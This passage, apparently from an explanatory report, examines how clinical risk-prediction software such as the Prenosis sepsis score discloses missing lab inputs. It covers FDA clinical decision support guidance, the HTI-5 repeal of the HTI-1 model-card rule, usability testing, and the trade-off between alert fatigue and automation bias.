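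The order leaves the design of the analysis to the manufacturer and sets no minimum accuracy for patients with missing results. Prenosis reported performance by the number of missing inputs, but not by which ones were missing. A doctor can't tell from those figures whether a missing bilirubin result matters more than a missing chloride result, although bilirubin had about five times as much influence on the score.

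Manufacturers must also monitor the product after release. Prenosis plans to compare data availability over time with an earlier reference period, which could detect a change in testing habits. If the data have drifted, the company plans to notify users, switch the score to "non-clinical use" or turn off access, and look for the cause.

Many risk calculators never go through this process, because American law excludes some software for health professionals from the definition of a medical device. One condition of the exclusion is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) recommends that, to meet this condition, the output include relevant unknowns, such as "missing, corrupted, or unexpected input data values". It also recommends that the software or its labelling identify the required inputs and explain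 in plain language how to obtain them.

This wording fits optional test results closely, but the guidance isn't binding, and developers may satisfy the condition in other ways. The guidance also applies only to tools for professionals, although patients are the users least likely to know that a blank field matters. FDA treats software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device, though under other policies it may choose not to enforce the requirements for some of these products. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists patient-facing tools among the subjects the guidance leaves out.

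Since January 2025, another American rule has required federally certified health record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool it offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these include the tool's intended use, known risks, validation and performance. The software could show them directly or behind a link, in what HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) calls a "plain language description". People often call this collection of facts a model card.

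The government is abolishing the requirement, which in early December 2026 has only a few weeks left. On 26 October 2026, the health department's technology office, ONC, finalised a deregulatory rule known as HTI-5 that eliminates the model cards (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Most of the rule takes effect on 27 December, 60 days after its publication on 28 October, and the rest on 1 January 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

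Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC justified the change partly by a lack of demonstrated clinical utility. In a letter about the proposal, the California Attorney General (2026) compared model cards to a nutrition label. Like the label, a card describes a product in general. It could include a warning that accuracy falls when lactate is missing, but only the screen with the result can show doctors that a particular patient's lactate is missing. A hospital can still ask its supplier for both the card and the on-screen notice.

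Under TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting prediction models, researchers who publish a model should tell users how to handle input data that are unavailable or of poor quality. If they did so consistently, hospitals would no longer have to guess how a published model is meant to handle a blank field.

### Whether the messages help

Telling users about missing results helps only if they understand the message and it leads them to make better decisions. Prenosis tested understanding with 30 people who had never used the score: 15 nurses, five doctors, five physician assistants and five nurse practitioners. During a video call, they answered questions about an image of the results screen. The tasks included distinguishing required inputs from optional ones and identifying what to do when the software gave no score. According to the public summary that Innolitics transcribed, every participant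 passed the 90% mark.

Participants worked under favourable conditions, with at least half an hour of training, usually a day or more before the test, and access to the manual. None of the main tasks in the summary required participants to judge how much to trust a score based on filled-in values. The study also had no comparison group that saw the screen without the list of missing inputs, so it can't show whether the list changes decisions.

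One objection is that extra detail may confuse people or make them ignore the screen. FDA advises developers to avoid information overload and put the information most relevant to the decision first. In the sepsis study, the software filled in at least one value for 697 of 1,002 patients (70%). If a warning appeared for each of them, users would soon stop noticing it.

The software could instead recalculate the score with several plausible values for the missing result and show the doctor a prominent warning only if the category changes. That would remove many warnings, because 222 of the 305 patients with complete data stayed in the same category even with all ten optional inputs hidden. The full list of missing inputs could remain one click away.

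A message can also falsely reassure people. A patient who reads that the tool has allowed for a missing result may conclude that the test is unnecessary. Doctors may also rely too much on a computer's suggestion. FDA calls this tendency automation bias and warns that it can lead people to follow bad advice or to do nothing because no alert appeared. The agency expects the problem to be worse when people have to act quickly. A warning that appears only when the category might change adds to this risk, because doctors may take its absence to mean that nothing important is missing.

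Removing the message wouldn't solve the problem, because an estimate of 6% shown alone is at least as reassuring as one shown with the possibility of 50%. The 17 clinicians who were uncomfortable with a cardiovascular tool's filled-in values and wide intervals may have been reacting sensibly to an uncertain estimate, but they lacked a next step. Naming the test that would settle the question gives them one, and adding wording such as "this estimate does not replace the test" takes one line.

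A hospital could find out which view is right by randomly assigning doctors to see the same cases with or without the message. Some cases should have a pending result that could put the patient above the referral threshold, and others should have a missing result that couldn't change the decision. A good message would increase testing or referral in the first group without increasing it in the second.
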